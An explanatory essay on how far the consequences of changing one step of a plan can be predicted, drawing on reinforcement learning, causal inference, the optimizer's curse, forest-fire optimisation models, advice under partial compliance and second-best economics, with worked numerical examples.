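# Changing one step of a plan: how far the consequences can be predicted, and when that calls for caution

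## What does it mean to change one step of a planned future?

A plan is a fixed list of steps, chosen in advance to bring about a future the planner wants. Plans seldom run exactly as written. The planner may make a mistake, another person may override a step, or an AI system carrying out the plan may do something that was not on the list. Several fields study how such a change affects the rest of the future, and how much of that effect anyone can predict. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act by collecting rewards, calculate how much reward a single wrong action loses. Statisticians study what can be learned from past records about an action nobody took. Physicists measure how fast a small disturbance grows, game theorists study how other people respond to a change, and philosophers debate whether unforeseeable effects should matter to a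 choice at all.

These fields share few terms, and some of those have different meanings. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of that field, that even "planning" can mean working out a sequence of actions or a rule for choosing them. An example small enough to check by hand helps keep such meanings apart.

### The traveller and what she does next

A traveller has a meeting in another town. She plans to take the 8:00 bus, change to the connecting train, and attend the meeting. If all of that happens, the morning is worth 10 to her, in arbitrary units. Today she takes the 8:10 bus instead, and the train has left by the time she reaches the station.

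How much worse off the later bus leaves her depends on what she does next, which we haven't yet specified. If she keeps to her list, she waits on the platform for the train on it, which has already gone, so she misses the meeting and ends with 0. If she takes the next train and comes in late, she gets 8. If she works out the best plan from where she now is, she takes the next train and also phones ahead so that her colleagues can start with something else, and she gets 9. The same deviation therefore loses her 10, 2 or 1.

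The continuation is what a person or system does after the changed step. It may be the old list of steps, a newly optimised plan, or a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, including unexpected ones. "Take the next train that stops in the right town" is a policy, and it works whether the traveller took the 8:00 bus, the 8:10 bus or a lift from a neighbour. Engineers call a continuation "open-loop" if it follows a list regardless of what happens, and "closed-loop" if each step depends on the latest observation. Some AI agents are open-loop. HuggingGPT, for example, fixes all its tasks from the user's first request and takes in no feedback while carrying them out, according to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models.

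Transport researchers have studied almost exactly the traveller's problem. Hall (1986), in *The Fastest Path through a Network with Random Time-Dependent Travel Times*, showed that when travel times are random and vary with the hour, the best strategy is a rule for choosing each next leg based on when one reaches the stop, and no single path can match it. Rambha, Boyles and Waller (2016), in *Adaptive Transit Routing in Stochastic Time-Dependent Networks*, give an example. A passenger rides one bus for 1 unit of time, then can either walk to her destination in 5 units or wait for a second bus. The second bus must first cross a stretch of road that takes 1 or 10 units, with equal probability. Walking takes 6 units in total, while waiting takes either 3 or 12, an average of 7.5, so the best fixed plan is to walk. But if she can learn at time 1 whether the second bus has cleared the slow stretch,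 she can wait if it has and walk if it hasn't, which lowers her average to 4.5.

The drawback of a policy is its size, because it has to cover every combination of bus locations, passenger location and time. In one problem, Rambha and colleagues started with roughly 10³¹ such combinations and pruned them to about 10¹⁰ to make the computation manageable. A list of three steps is much easier to write down, which is presumably why people plan that way.

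### Setting a step from outside

An intervention replaces one step, from outside, with something other than what the plan or policy would have done. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) defines the most common kind, the atomic intervention, as forcing one variable to a fixed value and cutting every link from its usual causes. Which bus the traveller catches normally depends on when she woke up, how long she looked for her keys, and whether it is raining. The intervention removes all those influences and puts her on the 8:10.

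The cut matters when someone uses past experience to estimate the effect of a change. If she mostly catches the 8:10 on mornings when she has overslept and left her papers at home, those mornings will make the later bus look worse than it is.

An intervention can also depend on what someone has observed. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) writes do(X = x) for setting X to a fixed value and do(X = g(Z)) for making X respond to other variables Z through a rule g. "Take the 8:10 today" is a fixed intervention, while "Take the 8:10 whenever the board shows the train running late" depends on what the board shows. *Identifying Optimal Sequential Decisions* (Dawid and Didelez, 2012) gives the example of patients on anticoagulants, who have regular blood tests. The doctor raises the dose if the blood clots too fast and lowers it if it clots too slowly. Nobody can say at the outset which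 doses a given patient will receive, because they depend on future test results.

Dawid and Didelez argue that the best strategy will typically be conditional in this way. They also show that records that are enough to work out the effect of a fixed series of doses may not be enough to work out the effect of a series that responds to the tests.

### Putting a number on one step

Write s for the traveller's situation at 8:00, with the bus at the stop, and a for an action open to her there. The value V(s) is the total outcome she can expect from s if she follows a stated policy from then on. With r for the reward at each step, and E for the average over everything chance might do:

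V(s) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T], starting in s and following the policy.

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total if she first does a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy only afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a) + V(s′)], where s′ is the situation in which a leaves her.

The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is then the expected gain or loss from changing one step, which Murphy calls the advantage. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference to score a single override of a chess player's move, after which the player chooses every later move as usual. For the traveller, a is taking the 8:10, and the only reward comes at the end of the morning.

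| Continuation | V(s) | Q(s, 8:10 bus) | Q − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the old list | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Take the next train | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Make a new plan and phone ahead | 10 | 9 | −1 |

V(s) is 10 in every row because the 8:00 bus always makes its connection, so the traveller has nothing to react to. If that bus misses the train one morning in five, V(s) drops to 8 for the traveller who keeps to her list (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) and to 9.6 for the one who takes the next train (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8). Taking the later bus then lowers the result by an average of 8 for the first traveller and 1.6 for the second, but not by that amount on any actual morning. On four mornings out of five it lowers the result by 10 or 2, and on the fifth it makes no difference, because the earlier bus would have missed the train as well. Q − V is an average over these mornings. The difference the later bus made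 this morning is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in this very case had one thing been different, and it can't be determined from the average.

Q − V can also be positive. If the policy was poor, changing a step may well improve matters. Unless the policy was already the best available, some single change can raise the expected total.

Changing how a plan continues can even change which first step is best. Murphy gives an example with two moves, each either up or down. Going down first earns 20 whatever the second move is. Going up first leads to one of two places with equal probability. In one, the second move must be up to earn 30, and in the other it must be down; the wrong move earns nothing. If both moves must be fixed in advance, going up first earns only 15 on average, so going down is better. But someone who can see where the first move led before choosing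 the second should go up, which guarantees 30.

Replanning often doesn't solve this problem. Model predictive control, a common engineering method, computes a whole sequence of actions, executes the first, looks at the result and computes a new sequence. In Murphy's example it goes down, because it compares only fixed sequences when it chooses. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) makes the general point that a planner has to take its ability to respond later into account when choosing the first action, because that ability changes what the action is worth. A traveller who would adapt well can overestimate how much worse the later bus would be because she imagines herself on the platform still following her old list.

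The best possible policy cannot do worse by being free to react, because it can ignore what it sees, but real policies fall short of this ideal. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reports that policies trained to imitate demonstrations often do better when they commit to 25 actions at a time than when they look again before each action. This may be partly because small errors accumulate when a policy keeps responding to its own mistakes. That may not be the whole explanation, because a policy that reacts to randomly delayed observations also performs well, though somewhat worse than the committed one. Whether reacting after a changed step reduces the effects of the change therefore depends on how good the reactions are.

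### Compared with what?

The baseline is the course of events against which a changed course is compared. In Q − V, the baseline is what the plan or policy would have done. Other baselines are possible, and they give different answers. If the traveller had stayed at home, the morning would have been worth 0. The same journey, the 8:10 bus followed by the next train, is therefore worth 2 less than the plan but 8 more than staying at home.

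Researchers who want to measure how much an AI system disturbs its surroundings have had to choose a baseline explicitly. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) discusses the starting state, which for the traveller is the world at 8:00, and a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one moment. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses a baseline of doing nothing from the beginning, which for the traveller is a morning in bed.

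All of these have drawbacks. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a test environment for side effects, points out that measuring from the starting state attributes to the agent everything that would have happened anyway. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* warns that doing nothing is not always safe. For example, it is dangerous to stop halfway across a busy road.

### Why the consequences may be unknown

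The example supplies every number. Real travellers lack most of them, and for reasons that call for different remedies.

A wrong model is one source of error. If the traveller works from last year's timetable, her values for V and Q may be wrong even if her arithmetic is correct. Dawid and Didelez acknowledge that the probabilities their method requires are not known in practice and have to be estimated from data. The model must also cover what happens after the changed step. Narayanan and colleagues point out that how a person will play on after an override, and how well that will turn out, are generally unknown, so they estimate both from records of games.

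Physical systems can amplify a difference too small to measure. The weather is the standard example of chaos, in which nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different ones. Even a correct model of the weather gives useful forecasts only for a limited time.

The consequences of changing a step also depend on what other agents do. *A strategy-based transit assignment model for unreliable networks* deals with lines so crowded that passengers may fail to board, and so need to decide beforehand what they will do if that happens. Whether the next train has room for the traveller depends on the decisions of hundreds of other people, some of whom are also trying to avoid the crowd. Her colleagues may wait for her or vote without her, and a better timetable would correct her model of the trains without helping her predict which they will do.

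Finally, she may not know the baseline, because she was not on the 8:00 bus and can only infer what would have happened to her there. In a random or chaotic setting, there may not be a single answer. SafeLife handles this by running the simulated world many times with the agent inactive and comparing the spread of results with the spread that follows the agent's actions, but the traveller cannot rerun her morning.

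"Unknown" can also mean several things. She may be sure that taking the later bus will leave her worse off, but not know whether the loss will be 1 or 10. Or she may not know the sign, since the deviation could be a gain if the 8:00 bus breaks down or the stranger beside her on the 8:10 offers her a job. An expected value can account for both kinds of doubt if she has some basis for the probabilities. But an outcome she has never imagined is missing from the list she averages over, so it carries no weight in V or Q, and the final figure doesn't show that the list is incomplete.

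## Is a small departure from an optimal plan usually cheap?

If the planner's model is correct and her list of outcomes is complete, there is reason to expect small departures from the best plan to lower the payoff only slightly, because a smooth curve has zero slope at its top. If the payoff still rose in one direction, a small move that way would improve it, and the plan would not have been the best one.

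Take a baker who lets dough rise for x hours and gets a payoff of 100 − 2(x − 5)². Five hours is best and earns 100. Missing that by 0.1 hours costs 0.02, and missing it by a whole hour costs 2. An error ten times as large costs a hundred times as much, because the cost grows with the square of the error. In general, for a smooth payoff f with its best point at x* and a deviation d:

f(x* + d) ≈ f(x*) + f′(x*)·d + ½ f″(x*)·d²

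The middle term is the first-order loss, which is zero because the slope f′(x*) is zero. The last term depends on how sharply the curve bends, so the nearly flat region around the optimum can be narrow. If the baker's formula had 200 in place of 2, being off by the same 0.1 hours would lower the result by 2.

The loss from a small change is also this small only when the plan is already optimal. A baker who stops at three hours scores 92, and stopping 0.1 hours earlier lowers her score by 0.82, which is 41 times the loss from the same change at the optimum of five hours.

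### Edges, limits and choices with no small version

The argument fails when there is a deadline, because the payoff jumps. The traveller who took the bus ten minutes later lost a whole connection. Good planning tends to make this worse, since it moves plans closer to such deadlines. If the traveller values sleep, the best time to leave home is the last moment that still catches the bus. Leaving a minute after that means missing the journey, a much bigger loss than the minute of sleep given up by leaving a minute early. Someone unsure when the bus will come should leave a margin, and the payoff is then smooth again.

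The argument also fails when there is a binding constraint, a limit that stops the planner from going further in a direction that would still improve the result. Suppose a haulier earns 3 for each tonne he loads, and his lorry may carry at most 5 tonnes. His best load is 5 tonnes, but his earnings are still rising at that point, so the loss from underloading is proportional to the shortfall. Loading 0.1 tonnes too little costs him 0.3, and loading a tonne too little costs him 3. Loading 0.1 tonnes too much may get him fined or break an axle.

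Many steps can't be changed by a small amount. There is no bus between the 8:00 and the 8:10, and a surgeon either operates or doesn't. For choices like these, the flatness of a smooth curve near its peak is no reason to think the second-best option is nearly as good as the best.

### What a correct model does guarantee

A weaker result covers every kind of choice. Write V* and Q* for the value and the action value when the policy is the best possible one. As Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) state in *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, a textbook,

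Q*(s, a) − V*(s) ≤ 0 for every situation s and every action a.

Doing a first and then following the best policy cannot earn more than V*(s), because otherwise a policy that did this would beat the best one. The textbook also proves that a single policy is best from every situation, so this limit holds even in situations that someone reaches only by mistake.

So under a correct model, no single deviation from an optimal policy can raise the expected total, though it can raise the actual total by chance. The result also assumes that whoever makes the change knows nothing relevant beyond s. A colleague who has just heard that the road is closed can improve on the policy, because s doesn't include the closure. The inequality shows only that the expected loss is not negative, so the loss may be a hundredth of a point or the entire value of the journey.

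### Adding up many deviations

What about a whole series of departures? It would be convenient if their costs simply added up, and Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that they do, provided that each cost is measured in the right place. They state the result for an endless run of steps in which later rewards count for less. For a fixed number of steps, with π the original policy and π′ a policy that departs from it any number of times, it reads:

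V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E_π′[A(s₀, a₀) + A(s₁, a₁) + … + A(s_T, a_T)]

Here A is the advantage, Q − V, for the original policy π, and E_π′ is the average over the situations and actions that occur under the new policy π′.

On average, each A(s, a) equals the reward at that step plus the change in V^π from that situation to the next. When we add up the steps, every intermediate V^π appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel and leave the total reward under π′ minus the starting value V^π(s₀).

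A van driver delivers 50 parcels a day on average when she follows her usual routine. One morning she takes a longer road. If she went back to the routine at that point, she would deliver 47 on average. Instead she also takes a long lunch, and going back to the routine after that gives an average of 42, which is 50 − 3 − 5. On an ordinary day the same lunch would have reduced the total by only 2 parcels, but after the longer road it put her in the evening traffic. Someone who estimated the effect of each departure on an otherwise normal day and added the two together would have predicted 45.

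If the original policy is optimal, every term in the sum is zero or negative, so a series of departures cannot help on average either. If no departure lowers the expected return by more than c in any situation where it might occur, then n departures lower it by at most cn. That condition is hard to check because records of the old policy show a change's value in the situations that policy reaches, while the identity depends on its value in the situations the new policy reaches. Kakade and Langford call this difficulty a "measure mismatch".

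Their paper also shows why a rare deviation differs from a slight one. If a second policy takes over with a small probability at each step, the expected total changes in proportion to that probability, apart from much smaller terms. A mistake that loses 2 and happens one day in a hundred therefore causes an average loss of 0.02 a day, or 0.2 if it happens one day in ten. If the driver makes the mistake a tenth as often, the average loss falls to a tenth, whereas the baker who makes her error a tenth as large cuts her loss to a hundredth.

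### How far a slightly wrong model can mislead

So far the planner has calculated with the true probabilities. When it uses a model instead, the simulation lemma can compare a policy's results in the model with its results in reality. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts this lemma with the identity above, which compares two policies in the same world, and treats both as basic tools.

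Suppose a policy runs for H steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The planner knows the rewards, but her probabilities for what happens next are slightly off. For any event at the next step, her figure differs from the true one by at most ε. (Statisticians call the largest such difference the total variation distance.)

An error at one step matters only through the rewards still to come. After the first step H − 1 rewards remain, with a total between 0 and H − 1. At worst, the model shifts a share ε of the probability from the best of those futures to the worst, which changes the expected total by ε(H − 1). An error at the second step can change it by at most ε(H − 2), and an error at the last step changes nothing, because no reward follows. With V̂ for the value the model predicts, the sum is:

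|V − V̂| ≤ ε[(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1 + 0] = εH(H − 1)/2

For 20 steps and an error of 0.01, the bound is 1.9 out of a possible 20. It grows with the square of the number of steps. At 40 steps it is 7.8 out of 40, and at 201 steps it equals the largest possible total and so rules nothing out.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the standard argument overcounts because it applies a new error of ε to all of the probability at every step, including the share that has already gone astray. Their corrected bound for H steps is H − [1 − (1 − ε)^H]/ε. With ε = 0.01, this is 1.79 for 20 steps, close to the older bound of 1.9, but about 113 for 200 steps, compared with 199.

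*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also shows that no proof can do better without further assumptions, by building an example that reaches the bound exactly. The real system in the example earns 1 at every step forever, but the model gives it a small chance at each step of entering a state that earns nothing and has no exit. If that chance is 0.01, the model predicts a total of 18.21 over 20 steps, while the system earns 20. The paper concludes that better guarantees will have to come from changing what such models learn to predict well, since the analysis itself can't be tightened.

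Suppose the estimated loss from a departure is 0.5. The estimates of Q and V may each be off by 1.9, so by this bound alone the true result could be anything from a loss of 4.3 to a gain of 3.3. It will usually be much closer to a loss of 0.5, because the two courses share most of their future and the errors in the shared part largely cancel. Still, a small estimated loss from a long calculation is weak evidence that there is any loss. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the model falls short of the truly optimal one by at most twice the error in value, here 3.8, so no departure from it can gain more than that.

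### Why the model is usually worse off the plan

The bound above uses the same ε for every step, but a planner rarely knows all parts of the world equally well. Agarwal and colleagues bound the error in probabilities estimated by counting how often each result followed an action. Their bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. If a firm has carried out its usual step 400 times and the alternative 4 times, the bound is ten times as large for the alternative.

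In the 20-step example, if the error is 0.01 at every step except a changed first step, where it is 0.1, the bound rises from 1.9 to 3.61. If the first step leads permanently into unfamiliar territory, so that the error is 0.1 at every step, the bound is 19 out of 20 and the prediction is almost useless.

In some versions of the simulation lemma, such as the one in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), the bound depends on the model's average error over the situations and actions that the policy encounters in the model. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) likewise requires a good model only for the policy under evaluation. This makes it easier to predict how the plan itself will go, but a model with an excellent record of forecasting the plan can still be untrustworthy about a departure from it.

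More records of the same behaviour may not help predict the effect of a different step. Kakade and Langford describe a row of positions in which two of the three available actions move left and one moves right, towards the goal. With 50 positions, a policy that picks actions at random takes about 10¹⁵ steps to get there. No log of feasible length would contain a visit to the goal, so it couldn't be used to estimate the value of a different step near it. They suggest starting some trials in positions the policy seldom reaches, which is practical for a bakery with a spare batch of dough but not for a government managing a currency.

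A departure widens the range of possible results, for better and for worse, which doesn't make it bad. The planner's estimate of the plan she chose is also flawed.

### The plan that looks best is probably overrated

When a planner estimates the value of several plans and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied how large it can be. Their simplest example, which *Optimizer's curse* on the Effective Altruism Forum reproduces, has three alternatives that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen plan is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

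In the same example, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, the middle one 0 and the lowest −0.85. Departing from the winner to the runner-up therefore appears to lose 0.85 on average, although it actually loses nothing.

The effect weakens when one alternative really is much better than the rest, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. An error in their simulation had made the disappointment look too small. They published corrected figures in 2007, some of which are below. The separation is the gap between the true values of the alternatives, in units of the standard deviation of the estimates.

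| Separation | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

At a separation of 1, the planner picks a worse alternative 27 times in 100, and in those cases the right departure would help her. But she doesn't know which cases those are, and the plan that scored highest is still her best single choice. She therefore shouldn't leave a plan just because it is overrated.

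Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards the typical value for plans of its kind, and moves noisier estimates further. This can change the ranking when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose such plans are typically worth 50, with a standard deviation of 10. An untried plan has an estimate of 80 with a standard error of 20, and a familiar one has an estimate of 70 with a standard error of 5. The correction lowers the first estimate to 56 and the second to 66, so a planner who had chosen the untried plan for its higher uncorrected estimate should expect to do better by switching to the familiar one.

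The correction requires a reasonable estimate of what is typical. Statisticians largely agree on the principle but have no single method. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that its author's own paper used the same kind of hierarchical Bayesian analysis a year after Smith and Winkler. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several corrections for randomised experiments and found that none was best in every case. The simple plug-in estimate did best when the options differed greatly, but cross-fitting, which uses separate data to pick the winner and to measure it, was better when they were similar.

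### Forests planted for one pattern of sparks

The errors discussed so far lie in the planner's estimates, but Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999) that optimisation can also make the system itself fragile. Their example is a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square is empty or holds one tree. A spark lands on a random square, more often in one corner than elsewhere. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of the grid that still holds trees after a spark.

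Planting trees at random works up to a critical density. Beyond that, most trees belong to one connected mass, a single spark can burn nearly all of them, and the yield falls towards zero. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, always on the square that raised the expected yield most. This produced a dense forest with a yield above 0.9. Lines of empty squares served as firebreaks, dividing the forest into compact patches that were small where sparks were common and large where they were rare.

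A forest with firebreaks planned for a particular pattern of sparks copes very well with that pattern and badly with anything else. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through to the next patch. Suppose a patch of 20 trees catches a spark with probability 0.1 and its neighbour of 200 trees with probability 0.01. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 + 0.01 × 200 = 4 trees. If one extra tree joins the patches, a spark in either can burn both, and the expected loss rises by about 20 trees, to 0.11 × 220, or about 24. Carlson and Doyle report that small changes to a randomly planted forest leave the distribution of fires unchanged.

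Changing where the sparks fall does similar damage. When they fall evenly over a forest planted for a concentrated pattern of sparks, large fires become more common than small ones. Even under the expected pattern, fire sizes follow a power law, in which fires become less frequent only slowly as their size grows, so very large ones are far from negligible.

Carlson and Doyle see the same combination of robustness and fragility in power grids, computer networks and living things, but they say the model does not realistically represent any of them. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), a review, accepts the general picture, citing an organism that tolerates large changes in its surroundings but dies of a microscopic infection.

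Critics have mostly attacked the power law. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle assumed three other power laws to derive it, when two would have been enough. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a version of the forest model exactly. They found a slope of −3/2 for the cumulative distribution of fire sizes, whereas Carlson and Doyle had found about −1 and measurements of real forest fires give −1/2. On this evidence, the model describes real forests poorly. But the point about the leaking firebreak doesn't depend on the slope, and Newman and colleagues don't dispute it.

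Their more important objection is that Carlson and Doyle's forester cares only about the average yield, so losing everything once is no worse than losing a hundredth of the forest a hundred times. When Newman and colleagues gave the forester an aversion to large losses, the largest patches shrank and fires that destroy the whole forest disappeared. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger aversion.

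A forester can make the patches much smaller than the optimal plan requires and give up less than two per cent of the yield, but a single tree in the wrong square may lead to the loss of far more timber than it contains. Newman and colleagues conjecture that this cautious design would also suffer less from misplaced trees and unexpected sparks, because two small patches that merge are still fairly small. They warn that in other models caution could lead to a larger loss.

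## Is the ideal step still right when the rest of the plan will not be followed?

The cautious forester prepares for accidents without knowing where they will happen, but planners often know who will carry out the later steps and roughly how well. A planner looking for the optimal plan judges each step on the assumption that every later step will be optimal too. If the later steps will fall short, a different step may do better.

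Suppose a chess player can choose between two moves. The sharp move wins by force, but only if she follows it with three difficult moves in a row, and any slip loses. She finds each difficult move 70 per cent of the time, so she wins with the sharp move about 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). The quiet move leads to an endgame that perfect players would draw, but players of her strength win it 60 per cent of the time and otherwise lose. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a chess engine that assumes perfect play rates the sharp move at 1 and the quiet move at ½. But she scores an average of 0.34 with the sharp move and 0.6 with the quiet one.

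### One borrowed move

Narayanan and colleagues asked which move an assistant should impose if it can override a player only once in a game. Since she plays the rest of the game herself, the best override is the move with the highest Q^H(s, a), the action value under H, how she usually plays. The engine's top move instead has the highest Q*(s, a), the action value under perfect play, so the two moves are guaranteed to be the same only if she plays perfectly.

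The best position for the override is the one where its advantage, Q^H − V^H, is largest. But the assistant sees the game one move at a time, so it has to decide whether to use its override now or save it for a bigger mistake later.

To estimate Q^H, Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from the online chess site Lichess. The network predicts a player's next move and the game's result from the position and the player's rating. They then took 100,000 random positions at each of five ratings, from 800 (a weak player) to 2400 (a very strong one). In each position they tried the move the player had made, the move the engine Stockfish chose, and the move with the highest estimated Q^H, which they call Valuemax. They used the network to play out the game 64 times after each move. Valuemax won most often at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish was more than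 2 percentage points at 800 and about 0.3 at 2400, which fits the theory, since stronger players make fewer mistakes to plan around.

The network that chose the Valuemax moves also played out the games, so errors in how it predicts human play could make those moves look better than they are. A study with real players avoids this problem, but detecting such small differences in ordinary positions could take tens of thousands of games. Narayanan and colleagues therefore picked 100 positions in which the network predicted that Valuemax would beat both alternatives by at least 20 points. Twenty players recruited through chess clubs played 600 games against the network from these positions, 200 after each kind of move.

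Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after a Valuemax move than after a Stockfish move or with no help. At the lowest ratings, the differences exceeded 35 points. The strongest players did equally well after Valuemax and Stockfish moves, although the network had predicted a 20-point gap.

The positions were selected for a large predicted gap, so the optimizer's curse could explain why the gap vanished among the strongest players, but not why it was larger than predicted among the weakest. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that their network underestimates how well strong players follow up an engine's move and may overestimate how well weak players do. The top group had only seven players, who played about 70 games after each kind of move, so the study could have missed a modest advantage. The study is good evidence that the engine's move can be the wrong one to give a weaker player,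 at least in positions chosen to show this. In ordinary positions, the simulated gain is 2.5 points or less.

The case for Valuemax weakens as overrides become more frequent. If the assistant will also supply two of the three difficult moves in the example, the sharp move wins 70 games in 100, more than the quiet move. Q^H is then too low for the sharp move, because it is calculated as if the player must find all three herself. The right value would be the one for the player and assistant together, but calculating it requires knowing when the assistant will step in, which is what the assistant is trying to decide.

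Narayanan and colleagues still used Q^H, as an approximation, and simulated whole games with different numbers of overrides. At a rating of 800, Valuemax did better than Stockfish even when the assistant replaced half the moves. At 2400, it did better only when the assistant replaced no more than about one move in twenty. At every rating, Stockfish did better once overrides became frequent enough, because much of the remaining game was then close to the expert play that its recommendations assume.

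### Advice that people follow some of the time

The players in the study sat down to a board on which the recommended move had already been made. Most advisers have no such power, and people may ignore them at any step. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe this with a single number θ, the share of the time that someone follows advice rather than habit:

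actual policy = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × habit

Following only part of good advice can give a worse result than following none of it. In one small example, a doctor hears about a new treatment she isn't used to prescribing. Her usual treatment is worth 0.5 per patient, on a scale where each period counts half as much as the one before. The new treatment is worth 0.55 if she also follows the advice about the next step, but −0.45 if she falls back on her habit at that step, because the patient then does badly. Her habit had never done harm before because she had never started the treatment that makes it harmful.

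If she follows each piece of advice half the time, half her patients get the usual treatment, a quarter get the new treatment with the right next step, and a quarter get it with the wrong next step. The average is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.55 − 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.275, little more than half of what she achieved without advice. The advice helps only if she follows it more than 95 per cent of the time. Half is realistic for some kinds of advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a World Health Organization estimate that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50 per cent among patients.

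They prove that for any level of compliance θ strictly between 0 and 1, there is some problem in which ideal advice leaves people worse off than no advice by an arbitrarily large amount. They propose choosing the advice that gives the best result after people have mixed it with their habits. Such advice never does worse than no advice, because the adviser can always recommend what people already do. Better compliance also never lowers the result, as long as the adviser adjusts the advice to the new level of compliance.

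How much the adjustment matters depends on people's habits as well as on θ. In a simulated machine-repair problem, where the operator always waited when not following the advice, unadjusted advice earned up to 13.34 per cent less than adjusted advice. The difference disappeared once the operator complied at least 88 per cent of the time. In a simulated treatment problem, the largest loss from unadjusted advice was 6.52 per cent if the doctor habitually gave a low dose, 0.97 per cent for a medium dose and almost nothing for a high one. An adviser who doesn't know θ can plan for its lowest plausible value. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this gives the best protection against the worst case.

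In the common situation where each decision affects only its own result, an adviser doesn't need to consider whether the advice will be followed. For example, if a doctor makes one decision about each of a series of unrelated patients, the ideal advice about one patient stays right however often she ignores the advice about the others.

The basic model treats a refusal as unrelated to the quality of the advice, but people sometimes refuse for good reasons. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71 per cent of a tool's recommendations. The overrides lowered profitability by 5.77 per cent overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, for which the tool had little history to learn from. The most successful algorithm in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*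 (2024) is designed on the assumption that people take advice only when they are unsure, so it concentrates on the cases they tend to get wrong. People helped by this algorithm made better decisions than either people without help or the best algorithm on its own.

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, look for the single short tip that would help most if people followed it. They don't account for the chance that people will refuse the tip, because they found it hard to predict which tips people would adopt. They score each tip by going through records of earlier play and adding up how much Q* would have risen if players had followed the tip wherever it applied.

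Narayanan and colleagues object that this neglects the mistakes people will make afterwards. The objection is right, though the formula that Bastani and colleagues start from does count later mistakes, each at the step where it happens. As an approximation, Bastani and colleagues ignore that a tip may lead people into situations where they make more mistakes, or more serious ones. That omission would matter a lot for the sharp chess move, but they report that in their own task the tips barely changed which situations people met.

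The task was an online game in which players assign jobs to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and try to finish four burgers quickly. In the harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds, and the best possible time becomes 34 steps. The algorithm's tip was "Server should cook twice", which looks wrong because the server cooks slowly. Players who saw it needed 37.1 steps on average in the last round, and 19 per cent of them finished in 34. Fewer than 1 per cent of the players who saw another tip or none did so. Earlier players had recommended letting the server cook once. More people followed that tip, but it helped less than the algorithm's.

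Bastani and colleagues also tried a tip that copied something the optimal policy often does, "Sous-chef should plate twice". Players who saw it did worse than those who saw no tip. The researchers suggest that the tip misled people because it concerned the end of the game, when little could still be gained, and didn't draw attention to the cooking that was delaying everything else.

### The second best

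Economists have a general theory of why copying part of an ideal plan can make things worse. In *The General Theory of Second Best*, first published in 1956, Lipsey and Lancaster (1973) showed that when an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting the other conditions is, in general, no longer the best course.

Two heaters in a room are enough to show this. Call their settings x and y. The room is comfortable when x + y = 2, and each heater runs most cheaply at 1. The loss is

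(x + y − 2)² + ½(x − 1)² + ½(y − 1)²

where the first term measures discomfort and the other two measure running costs. The best settings are x = y = 1, with no loss. Now the first heater breaks and x is stuck at 0. Leaving y at 1 gives a loss of 1 + ½ = 1.5. To find the best y, set the slope of the loss to zero: 2(y − 2) + (y − 1) = 0, so y = 5/3, and the loss falls to 0.83. The second heater should run well above the setting that was right for it in the original plan.

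A partial repair can also do harm. Suppose x is 0 and y is 2, so the room is warm but both heaters run inefficiently, for a loss of 1. Moving either heater alone to its ideal setting of 1 raises the loss to 1.5, and only moving both brings it to zero. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* makes the same point about policy, that when an economy violates two or more of the conditions, removing one violation may not help, and adding another may be an improvement.

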